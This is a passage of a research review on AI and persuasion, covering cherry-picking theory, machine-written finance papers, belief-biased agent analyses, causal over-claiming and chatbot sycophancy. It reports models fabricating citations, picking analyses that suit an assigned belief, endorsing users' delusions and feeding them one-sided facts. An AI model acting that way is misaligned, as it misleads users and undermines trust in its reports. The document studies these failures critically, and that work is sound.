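*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats the narrator's task as a computational problem. The narrator has a list of true facts and wants the receiver to assign a claim at least some target probability, say 90%. The narrator chooses which facts to report, and the receiver updates on those. The problem is to decide whether any selection of facts will bring the receiver to at least 90%.

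Checking a proposed selection is quick. It requires finding the possibilities consistent with all the reported facts and working out how likely the claim is among them. Finding the selection can take far longer, because the effect of each fact depends on the others. A suspect's flight abroad the day after a theft looks like evidence of guilt, but less so if the jury also hears that he booked it a year earlier. With 30 facts there are more than a billion possible selections, and each further fact doubles the number. Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that a solution is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

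Wojtowicz's proof has a gap. It relies on a case in which no fact counts against the claim, so the narrator could simply report everything. The result still holds, and a different argument shows why the narrator's problem is hard. Suppose the claim could be false in many ways, each likely enough to keep the receiver below 90%. Each fact rules out several of these, but it also rules out a few of the ways the claim could be true. Some chance that the claim is false will remain whatever the narrator reports, and it grows relative to the chance that the claim is true with each fact he adds, so he can't report too many. He needs a small set of facts that together rule out all the other ways the claim could be false. This is the set-cover problem, a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

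The first of the theory's four assumptions about receivers is that they accept other people's explanations instead of working out their own. Wojtowicz suggests that they do this partly because explanations are harder to find than to check. But a receiver can easily check only whether the reported facts support the claim. She would need the omitted facts to find out whether they undermine it.

The result concerns the worst case, and cherry-picking is often easy. As Wojtowicz points out, a narrator who wants to show that an average is high can report only the highest measurements. The theorem helps explain why persuasion has employed so many skilled people, but it applies to any computer, so the hard cases are as hard for an AI system as for a person. AI matters more in ordinary cases, where a few dozen attempts produce a good enough story and the main obstacle used to be the labour of making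 each one.

### What four attempts can buy

The startup founder from the previous section may need even fewer attempts. Suppose his record were failure, success, failure, success, success, which suggests no particular turning point. The true story, a constant success rate, has the same fit as before, 1/60, and gives the same forecast of 4/7, or 57%. The founder can try a break in four places.

| Startups that count | Fit | Forecast for the sixth startup |
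|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 1/60 | 57% |
| Last four | 1/40 | 67% |
| Last three | 1/72 | 60% |
| Last two | 1/36 | 75% |
| Last one | 1/60 | 67% |

The record is 1.7 times as probable under the explanation "only the last two count" as it is under the truth, and accepting that explanation raises the forecast from 4/7 to 3/4.

The founder could also divide his startups by type of customer instead of date. If the second, fourth and fifth sold to businesses and the other two sold to consumers, he could say that the type of customer mattered. That story would have a fit of 1/12, five times that of the truth, and its forecast for a sixth startup that also sells to businesses would be 80%. Details like this are easy to find. If a yes-or-no detail has an even chance of applying to each startup, it has a 1 in 16 chance of separating the successes exactly from the failures, so a list of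 50 unrelated details would contain about three that did.

A spreadsheet could find the matches, but a language model can also list the details and give a plausible reason why one of them should matter, so the story doesn't seem far-fetched.

### Several theories for each stock-market pattern

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, combined items from companies' accounts into more than 30,000 signals that might predict which shares will do well, and kept the 95 that passed a series of tests. A language model then wrote complete academic papers about each signal, and each paper gave a different theory of why the signal worked. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, the model was Claude Opus 4.1, and it wrote four papers per signal. The model produced all 380 papers in about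 12 hours.

The tests were strict. The working-paper version, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), lists how many signals survived each stage, ending with 96 instead of 95.

| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 31,460 |
| Without duplicates and signals with too little data | 17,074 |
| Significant difference in returns between the top and bottom tenth of shares | 7,102 |
| Still significant with fifths instead of tenths and more weight on large companies | 640 |
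| Still significant after allowing for six factors known to affect returns | 183 |
| Still significant after comparison with similar published patterns | 96 |

If all 17,074 signals had been pure noise, about 850 would have passed the first significance test by luck, but 7,102 passed. Many of the signals overlap, and picking the best of thousands exaggerates how well they work, but a language model had not simply imagined these patterns. The researchers mass-produced the explanations for them.

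Their prompt for the introduction asked for about 300 words on the economic mechanisms behind the signal, with citations, followed by a summary of the results. Each paper therefore presents a hypothesis and then the results that confirm it, although the model already had the results when it wrote the hypothesis. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and the working paper credits its machine-written papers to a fictitious I. M. Harking. Some of the citations were to works that do not exist. Another model had given the signals respectable-sounding names, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin" for the ratio of a company's current assets to its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization.

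According to Novy-Marx and Velikov's online summary of *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, one of the four papers about each signal had to explain it by the slow spread of information among investors, one by companies' production decisions and one by households' consumption, while the fourth could use any theory. The differences matter to an investor because a pattern caused by investors being slow to notice something should fade once they do, while an extra return that compensates for a risk may well last. Someone who read only one of the papers could form a definite view of whether the pattern will last. But all four report the same results, and the model wrote each theory to match them, so the match is no reason to prefer any of the theories.

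Human researchers also write explanations after the fact, and Novy-Marx and Velikov argue that reviewers encourage this by demanding an "economic story". They cite Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who compared patterns from peer-reviewed research with patterns from plain data mining. Both kept only about half of their predictive power in later data. On that evidence, having a published explanation did little to predict which patterns would last. A person needs much longer than two minutes to write a finance paper, so AI removes a practical limit on how many of these explanations can be written.

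The project shows how easily a model can supply explanations, but not how many people would believe them. The headline of Penn State's article calls the papers indistinguishable from human work, but when the working paper came out, the researchers were still planning to check systematically whether the citations were real and whether the hypotheses matched the results.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

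In the finance project, the statistical results stayed fixed and only the story varied. An AI agent, a model that can write and run code over many steps, can also vary the results. Analysts must choose which cases to include, how to measure each quantity and what to control for, and different reasonable choices can lead to different results.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's assigned beliefs would influence these choices. They used four questions on which researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, 20 agents read a short paragraph that gave them one belief, and another 20 read one that gave them an opposing belief. All 160 agents ran on Claude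 Sonnet 4.6 and had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody told them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its final report.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results. Human research teams, 42 in all, had already analysed the immigration data. Both the teams and the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the estimates of teams for and against immigration differed by 2.8 points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Each analysis took an agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

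Miao and colleagues also shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points but did not disappear (p = 0.000001), so the agents' choices alone must have produced what remained. Because this gap was 60% smaller than with the real data, features of the real data probably gave the agents more ways to produce one. For example, countries with many immigrants differ from other countries in many respects, and an analyst can defend several methods of handling those differences.

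Most of the reports looked sound. After other agents had criticized and revised them, 86% passed a final AI review for major errors, and the results above come only from those. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). That is a fairly loose standard, because the reviewers often disagreed, with agreement averaging 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also saw only a summary of the analysis each agent had chosen, much as a journal's readers would, and nothing about the 99 it had left out.

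### Exploration and selection

Unlike most human researchers, the agents left a full record of what they tried, so Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap arose. After the first round, agents with opposing beliefs had almost identical results. They then used their earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened from round to round. It widened again at the end, when agents tended to choose a final analysis that suited their assigned belief better than their average analysis from the last round. Both the choice of what to try next and the choice of a final analysis contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

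The reasoning traces contain an example of the first stage. An agent assigned an anti-immigration belief found a small negative effect and treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent assigned the opposite belief found essentially the same effect, attributed it to differences between countries, and decided to control for them. That is a reasonable justification, and the first agent could have given it too, so the bias lay in which results led an agent to search further. Across all the agents' analyses, such controls made a negative conclusion somewhat more likely, so adding them was not a reliable way to get a positive result.

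The choice of measure had a larger effect. An analyst can count the immigrants who live in a country or those who arrive in a given period. The odds of a positive conclusion were about five times as high in analyses based on arrivals as in other analyses, and about one-ninth as high in analyses based on residents. Both measures are reasonable, but the odds of using arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

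Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. An agent could still find many positive results among the other 29% and report one without any error that a reviewer would notice. Choosing the most favourable analysis that will pass review is much like what narrators do in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, where they choose the most favourable story that fits well enough. A later section covers the m-value, Miao and colleagues' proposed measure of how extreme a reported result is among the possible analyses.

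### Beliefs compared with instructions

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a much weaker effect of beliefs. In each of about 5,000 runs, an agent based on one of four models tested one of three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, or that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. Of the five kinds of prompt, one was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, one asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and one openly encouraged it to search for a significant result.

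Compared with agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, those told it was plausible supported it only modestly more often, while those given the fifth prompt supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the question. Bertran and colleagues conclude that actively searching for a result matters far more than expecting one.

The amount of searching may also explain why beliefs had more effect in the study by Miao and colleagues. They required every agent to fit 100 models and pick one, and the gap was close to zero after the first ten. Bertran's agents could try as many analyses as they liked within an hour, but weren't required to keep going. A belief may have little effect on a single analysis and much more when the agent has many results to choose from. This explanation remains a guess until somebody varies the number of attempts directly, because the studies also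 differed in their models, questions and wording, and one measured estimates while the other mainly counted yes-or-no conclusions.

Bertran and colleagues had another model audit each run, and it rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with 21% to 23% of the runs with other prompts. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. Unlike the reviewers in the immigration study, the auditor read the full transcript, including the code and intermediate results, so it could detect an agent searching for a result. A summary of the final analysis would not show that search.

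### Disagreement without assigned beliefs

Agents also disagree when nobody gives them a belief or a goal. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American share fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. One feature was trading volume. Agents who measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, and those who counted shares found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be true, since the price of a share can rise while the number of shares traded falls. But someone who hears only one answer, with a story about why trading grew or shrank, gets a misleading picture.

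An agent's choice of method depended strongly on the model it ran on. Of the agents running on Claude Sonnet, 87% used one standard measure of market efficiency, while all those running on Claude Opus used another. In a smaller test with OpenAI's models, 34 of 35 agents measured volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A user who consults only one model may therefore never learn that another would have given her the opposite answer.

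Gao and Xiao then had other agents review the reports. After the reviews, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports and revised their work again. This time many estimates converged, apparently because the agents were copying. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Gao and Xiao modelled it on a human study that involved 343 researchers and about 27 years of work.

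The agents used a narrower range of methods than people had, so asking many copies of a model is not the same as asking many analysts. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none calculated changes from one period to the next, a method that 58% of the human teams had used. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year.

Some disagreement comes from a model's prior beliefs. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents invented medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the exposure was either alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. Yang had built a harmful effect into the data. An agent could make it shrink or vanish by controlling for medical visits and medication after the exposure, which is a mistake because the exposure may have led to them.

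GLM-5.2 found harm in every run about alcohol but in only 12% of the runs about vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 based its answer on the mistaken analysis in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs. After running the correct analysis, it ran an average of about 4.5 more commands in the vaccination runs and 1.1 in the alcohol runs.

Prior knowledge can justify some of the difference. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, so an analyst needs less evidence to accept it as a cause. But prior knowledge doesn't justify choosing a method by its result. To test whether the models did this, Yang made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake produced a false sign of harm. GLM-5.2 now made the mistake in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs, the reverse of its earlier pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash also reversed, at lower rates. Claude Opus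 4.8 made the mistake in neither case, so the evidence against it is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol never based its answer on the mistaken analysis in either set of records, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

With clearer instructions, GLM-5.2 found harm in more of the vaccination runs, but still missed it in most of them. The share of runs in which it found harm rose from 12% to 28% when Yang specified that the question was about the total effect of the exposure, and to 46% when Yang also identified which measurements came after the exposure.

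### Reading causes into coincidences

A user may show a model two things that are correlated and ask for help without requesting a causal story. The early evidence on whether the model then treats one as the cause of the other is weak.

*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) gave three models summaries of 100 absurd correlations, such as the one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of patents granted in the United States, and asked for headlines that were both catchy and honest. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a causal link in about a third of their headlines, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. Human-written press releases make the same mistake about 22% of the time, according to a study the paper cites. All three models suggested causal links more often when the user wrongly said that the research had found one. However, a request for a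 catchy headline invites exaggeration, so the experiment is weak evidence of how models answer a plain question.

In a second study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the same three models read 1,000 sets of medical records in which patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues counted any rating above zero as an illusion, which is too strict, because some of the treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and a few dozen records are no reason to conclude that paracetamol is useless. But the models rated invented treatments no lower, which prior knowledge can't explain. Carro and colleagues add that models may avoid the ends of a scale,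 and that the study had no comparable human ratings.

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, mostly older or smaller ones, with 100 people on each of three tasks. In one task, participants read 16 good and 8 bad reports about a large company and 8 good and 4 bad reports about a small one, then chose one to invest in. Most of the models chose the large company significantly more often than not, which Mai and colleagues call an illusion because the proportions are equal. But the preference can be rational. The rule that gave the startup investor her forecast puts the chance that the next report is good at 17/26, or 65.4%, for the large company and 9/14, or 64.3%, for the small one. A model that always chose the large company would be using the evidence correctly. A second task, about two animal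 communities, has the same flaw.

In the third task, which is more relevant here, participants read about events that might or might not be connected and rated the link from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. Mai and colleagues report that models were more inclined than people to infer a causal connection. The task had only two scenarios, so it can't show how general the tendency is.

The most useful evidence comes from tests of newer models on more ordinary requests. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on six correlations between a company's use of AI and its results. None of the figures justified a causal conclusion, for reasons such as the lack of a comparison group. Okumura presented the same figures either for academic scrutiny or as a basis for practical advice, and checked whether the model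 warned that they did not establish a cause.

The models gave an adequate warning in 92% to 100% of their answers to academic prompts, but in only 7% to 18% of their answers to practical ones. When the user wanted a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, just 1 of 200 answers contained such a warning. Okumura then asked each model to reconsider its judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships", and 71% to 100% of the revised answers were suitably cautious.

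An answer counted as good only if it did all three of the following: admit that the evidence was insufficient, identify what was wrong with it and propose a further check. An answer that fell short did not necessarily assert a cause. The test also used only six scenarios, all on one theme. But the contrast between the two kinds of prompt was very large, and it appeared in all four models. The models could evidently produce the warning, and Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness suppresses it when a user wants advice.

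The reminder worked partly because it pointed to the flaw. A manager who already suspects that a correlation is misleading can type one sentence and get a good explanation of why. But a manager who assumes the correlation is causal and asks how to present it to the board will probably get a fluent rationale without an adequate warning.

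## Answers that follow the user's own beliefs

A manager who asks an AI model how to present a correlation to the board also reveals what she believes. The model can strengthen that belief by giving her material that agrees with it, even without any plan to persuade her. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the startup founder looked for a story to fit a fixed record, whereas here the AI system finds evidence to fit the user's story. Training on approval can encourage this form of sycophancy.

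### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how answers that follow a user's beliefs can mislead her even if she reasons perfectly. She has some evidence and several possible explanations for it. She tells the assistant one of them, which the theory assumes she picks at random, in proportion to how probable she finds it. A sycophantic assistant then draws its next example from the world as it would be if her guess were right, whereas an unbiased one would ignore her guess and draw from the world as it is. She doesn't know the assistant is doing this, so she updates her beliefs as though the example were independent evidence.

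Suppose a user thinks it 60% likely that films are getting longer, when they are actually getting shorter. She asks the assistant to compare a recent film with an older one. The recent film would be longer in 80% of such pairs if films were getting longer, and in 20% if they were getting shorter. By Bayes' rule, a pair in which the recent film is longer raises her belief to 86%, and a pair in which it is shorter lowers it to 27%.

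| What she tells the assistant | Where the example comes from | Her average belief in "longer" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Longer" | her guess | 74% |
| "Shorter" | her guess | 39% |
| Either | the world | 39% |

Six in ten such users say "longer" and four in ten say "shorter". Across all of them, average belief after a sycophantic answer is 0.6 × 74% + 0.4 × 39% = 60%, exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any hypothesis h:

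average of posterior(h) = P(h).

Users guess according to their beliefs and the examples follow their guesses, so each kind of example appears as often as the users already expected. Such examples can't move the group towards the truth, but they make individuals more certain. If the conversations went on, about 60% of users would become nearly certain that films are getting longer, and the other 40% nearly certain of the opposite.

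To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Wason's number puzzle with GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. They stated a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received a new sequence from the AI. They gave three answers in all, so they saw only two sequences from the AI. The table shows how many of the 504 people who gave a final answer found the rule.

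| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's rule | 14.1% |
| No instruction, except to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's rule | 8.4% |
| No instruction | 5.9% |

An AI given no instructions about sequences left people about as badly off as one told to confirm their guesses. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points, compared with a rise of 9.5 points for people given confirming sequences and a fall of 56.8 points for people given random ones.

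Growing more confident would have been the right response if the AI had picked 8-10-12 at random from the sequences that fit the rule. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. There are 720 ways to arrange three different even numbers up to 20, and all of them fit the true rule, but only eight go up by two. A random pick would therefore have been 90 times as likely to produce 8-10-12 under the narrow rule as under the true one.

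Contrary to prediction, people who got contradicting sequences did not find the rule significantly more often than those who got confirming ones (p = 0.14). A sequence such as 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but can still lead people to think the numbers must rise, which may be why random sequences worked better. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating. Even if all of them had failed, about 25% of that group would have found the rule. A larger concern is that a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake may not resemble a conversation about politics or health.

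### Three rounds of a spiral

The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident in outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in logs of such conversations attributed grand significance to the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether sycophancy could cause such a spiral in a perfectly rational person.

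Their example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The probability that she says "dangerous" equals her current belief that they are.
2. The bot privately finds two relevant facts, such as headlines. Each headline has a 40% chance of being alarming if vaccines are safe and a 60% chance if they are dangerous.
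3. The bot reports one headline. With probability 1 − π (pi), it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The parameter π measures how sycophantic the bot is. The bot would support the view that vaccines are safe as readily as the view that they are dangerous, and it has no goal of making the user fear them.

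A user who assumes that the bot is impartial treats every report as a randomly chosen headline. An alarming report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. The table shows how the belief changes for a user who starts at 50% and happens to say "dangerous" three times, with a sycophantic reply each time. One version of the bot can invent headlines, while the other has to report a real one.

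| Round | The two real headlines | Bot that can invent | Her belief in "dangerous" | Factual bot | Her belief in "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one alarming, one reassuring | alarming, true | 60% | alarming | 60% |
| 2 | both reassuring | alarming, invented | 69% | reassuring | 50% |
| 3 | one alarming, one reassuring | alarming, true | 77% | alarming | 60% |

As her belief grows, she becomes more likely to voice it again, which gives the bot another chance to support it. Her confidence passes 99% once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

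Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Very few did with an impartial bot. The share was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached half at π = 1, where the reports carry no information about vaccines. A bot that invented headlines at random, regardless of what the user had said, misled fewer users at every level of π above zero. Matching invented headlines to the user's opinion therefore does more harm than inventing them alone.

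### Why true facts can still mislead

Forcing the bot to report only real headlines made spirals rarer in the simulations but did not prevent them. When vaccines are safe, an impartial bot gives an alarming report 40% of the time. A factual but sycophantic bot gives a worried user the more alarming of two headlines. Its report is alarming unless both headlines are reassuring, so the user gets an alarming report 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time. Each report is true, but the user wrongly assumes the bot chose the headline at random.

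With these numbers, if the bot is always sycophantic, alarming reports become more common than reassuring ones once her belief that vaccines are dangerous passes about 71%, and from then on that belief tends to grow. In a conversation of unlimited length, about 15% of this bot's users would at some point become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, compared with 0.8% of an impartial bot's users.

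The bot also has only two headlines to choose from. With ten, at least one would be alarming 99.4% of the time, so the bot could support a worried user's belief almost as reliably as if it were free to lie. A chatbot that can search the web can find far more than ten facts on most subjects.

### A user who expects sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then told the user how a sycophantic bot works, but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns about the bot and vaccines at the same time. If she says "dangerous" in the first round and a bot that can invent headlines agrees, its report is only slightly more probable if vaccines are dangerous (80%) than if they are safe (70%), so her belief that they are dangerous rises to 53%, instead of the 60% it would reach if she gave the report full weight. If the bot contradicts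 her, she does give the report full weight, and her belief falls to 40%.

Spirals became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial bot. Above 0.5 the rate of spirals fell, because informed users quickly notice a bot that nearly always agrees. Factual bots were harder to detect than bots that invented headlines, and they misled informed users more often. A real headline is still some evidence, so an informed user who hears an alarming one from a factual bot in the first round moves to 58%.

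The remaining risk to an informed user is small. If her initial expectations about bots are right on average, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood is at most about 1 in 99. The same reasoning limits how often a story chosen in advance can beat the truth. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when a billion people use chatbots. Real users may also fail to discount a chatbot's agreement as much as they should. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose delusional conversations the *New York Times* reported, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

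However, the user in this model hears only from the bot, while real people also read the news and talk to friends and doctors. Suppose that a user reads one randomly chosen headline after every answer from an always-sycophantic factual bot. If she is already nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous, one headline per answer is not quite enough to correct her belief, but two are. One is enough if the bot is sycophantic 60% of the time. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which strong outside evidence can reverse an entrenched false belief but a bot that cherry-picks facts is harder to counter. Neither model shows how much independent evidence people seek. Batista and Griffiths cite Leung and Urminsky's finding that people often search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine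 health effects", so their other sources may also favor what they already believe.

### Agreeable chatbots and real users

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group used a version instructed to validate their views on gun control, another used a version that challenged those views, and a third used a version with no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the validating version made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The challenging version made them 2.28 points less extreme, and the version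 with no instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. Chatbots that supplied one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made conversations more enjoyable. This fits both mathematical models, in which selective evidence causes the harm and praise plays no part. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Most people therefore seem closer to the modeled user who assumes the chatbot is impartial than to the one who expects sycophancy.

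The effects look larger when people discuss their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose actions the chatbot endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence.

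Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so the gap may come as much from the disapproving chatbot as from the agreeable one. It was also impossible to say who had been right in the real conflicts. The invented conflicts avoid this second problem because they came from online posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The effect on how right participants felt was even larger in those conflicts.

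*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no advice and found that a sycophantic chatbot can reduce disagreement. In the experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. People with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without it, and they made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

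The other 38% of the considerations probably explain much of this. Someone who leans towards a choice has usually already thought of reasons for it, so the reasons against it are more likely to be new. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. In the number puzzle, by contrast, a confirming sequence contained no evidence against the player's rule. A mildly one-sided assistant can therefore leave people better informed than no assistant, but one that omits nearly all contrary evidence may not. However, the effects of four minutes with a chatbot on an unfamiliar decision are a poor guide to the effects of weeks of conversation about a belief the user cares about.

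Whether people want more agreement is less clear than the first two sets of experiments suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. They rated a version that put accuracy before agreement as less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the default, but did not rate sycophantic versions any higher than the default. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users like. The accuracy-first version may also have had a colder tone, and the experiment did not separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. Participants were about equally likely to change their opinions with every version.

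### How sycophantic models are, and whether this is changing

Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70%, based on tests of three models by Fanous and colleagues. Iyer explains that those tests counted a model as sycophantic in 58% of cases, including cases where it gave up a wrong answer for the user's right one. According to Batista and Griffiths, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the 58% is a poor guide to how often a model would support a false belief.

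Other tests give very different figures because they measure different behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of online posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Wang and colleagues, whom Batista and Griffiths cite, found that models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Gemini even ranked as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least sycophantic on another.

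A trend is visible only when the same test covers old and new models. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT obviously sycophantic, and its later models do better on at least one demanding test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had other models write the replies.

| Model | Sycophantic behaviour | Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion |
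|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 16% |

Delusional behaviour has fallen substantially, but sycophancy has only returned to the level of a model older than GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues found no steady improvement with newer models in general, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend among 54 models from eight companies.

Other results for recent models are mixed. Reviewers in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims, but often after a sentence that seemed to validate them. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of two-choice questions, compared with 50% for a neutral model. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model's final answer was correct 60% of the time by default and 82% of the time when it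 was told to put accuracy first. OpenAI has released newer models since, so these figures may overstate the problem today.

Short tests may understate the problem. In Moore and colleagues' analysis, adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

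## What the theory predicts when a few AI systems explain the world to many people

A sycophantic chatbot misleads its users one at a time and in different directions. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of persuasion partly answers a separate question, whether a few AI systems could change how a whole society interprets events. But they wrote it about human persuaders such as brokers, lawyers and politicians, and it applies to chatbots only as far as its four assumptions about receivers are true of chatbot users.

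### Chatbot users as receivers

The assumption that receivers don't invent stories themselves fits people who turn to a chatbot because they have no explanation of their own. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) cites work by Kendall and Oprea showing that people struggle to form or express a mental model, so someone may look at data without having a story to explain them. The assumption is wrong for users who already have a story, like the manager who believed that her correlation was causal. A chatbot will also give rival explanations, which a broker has no reason to do, but only to users who think to ask.

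The assumption that receivers judge stories by fit alone is too strong for people in general. Burkovskaya and Starkov mention an experiment by Aina and Schneider in which many people relied only on the best-fitting story, but Ambuehl and Thysen found that many others used different rules. Chatbots may make the assumption more accurate for their users, because people reject some well-fitting stories that sound far-fetched, and a language model can attach a plausible reason to almost any story. This is an inference from what the models can write, not a measured effect.

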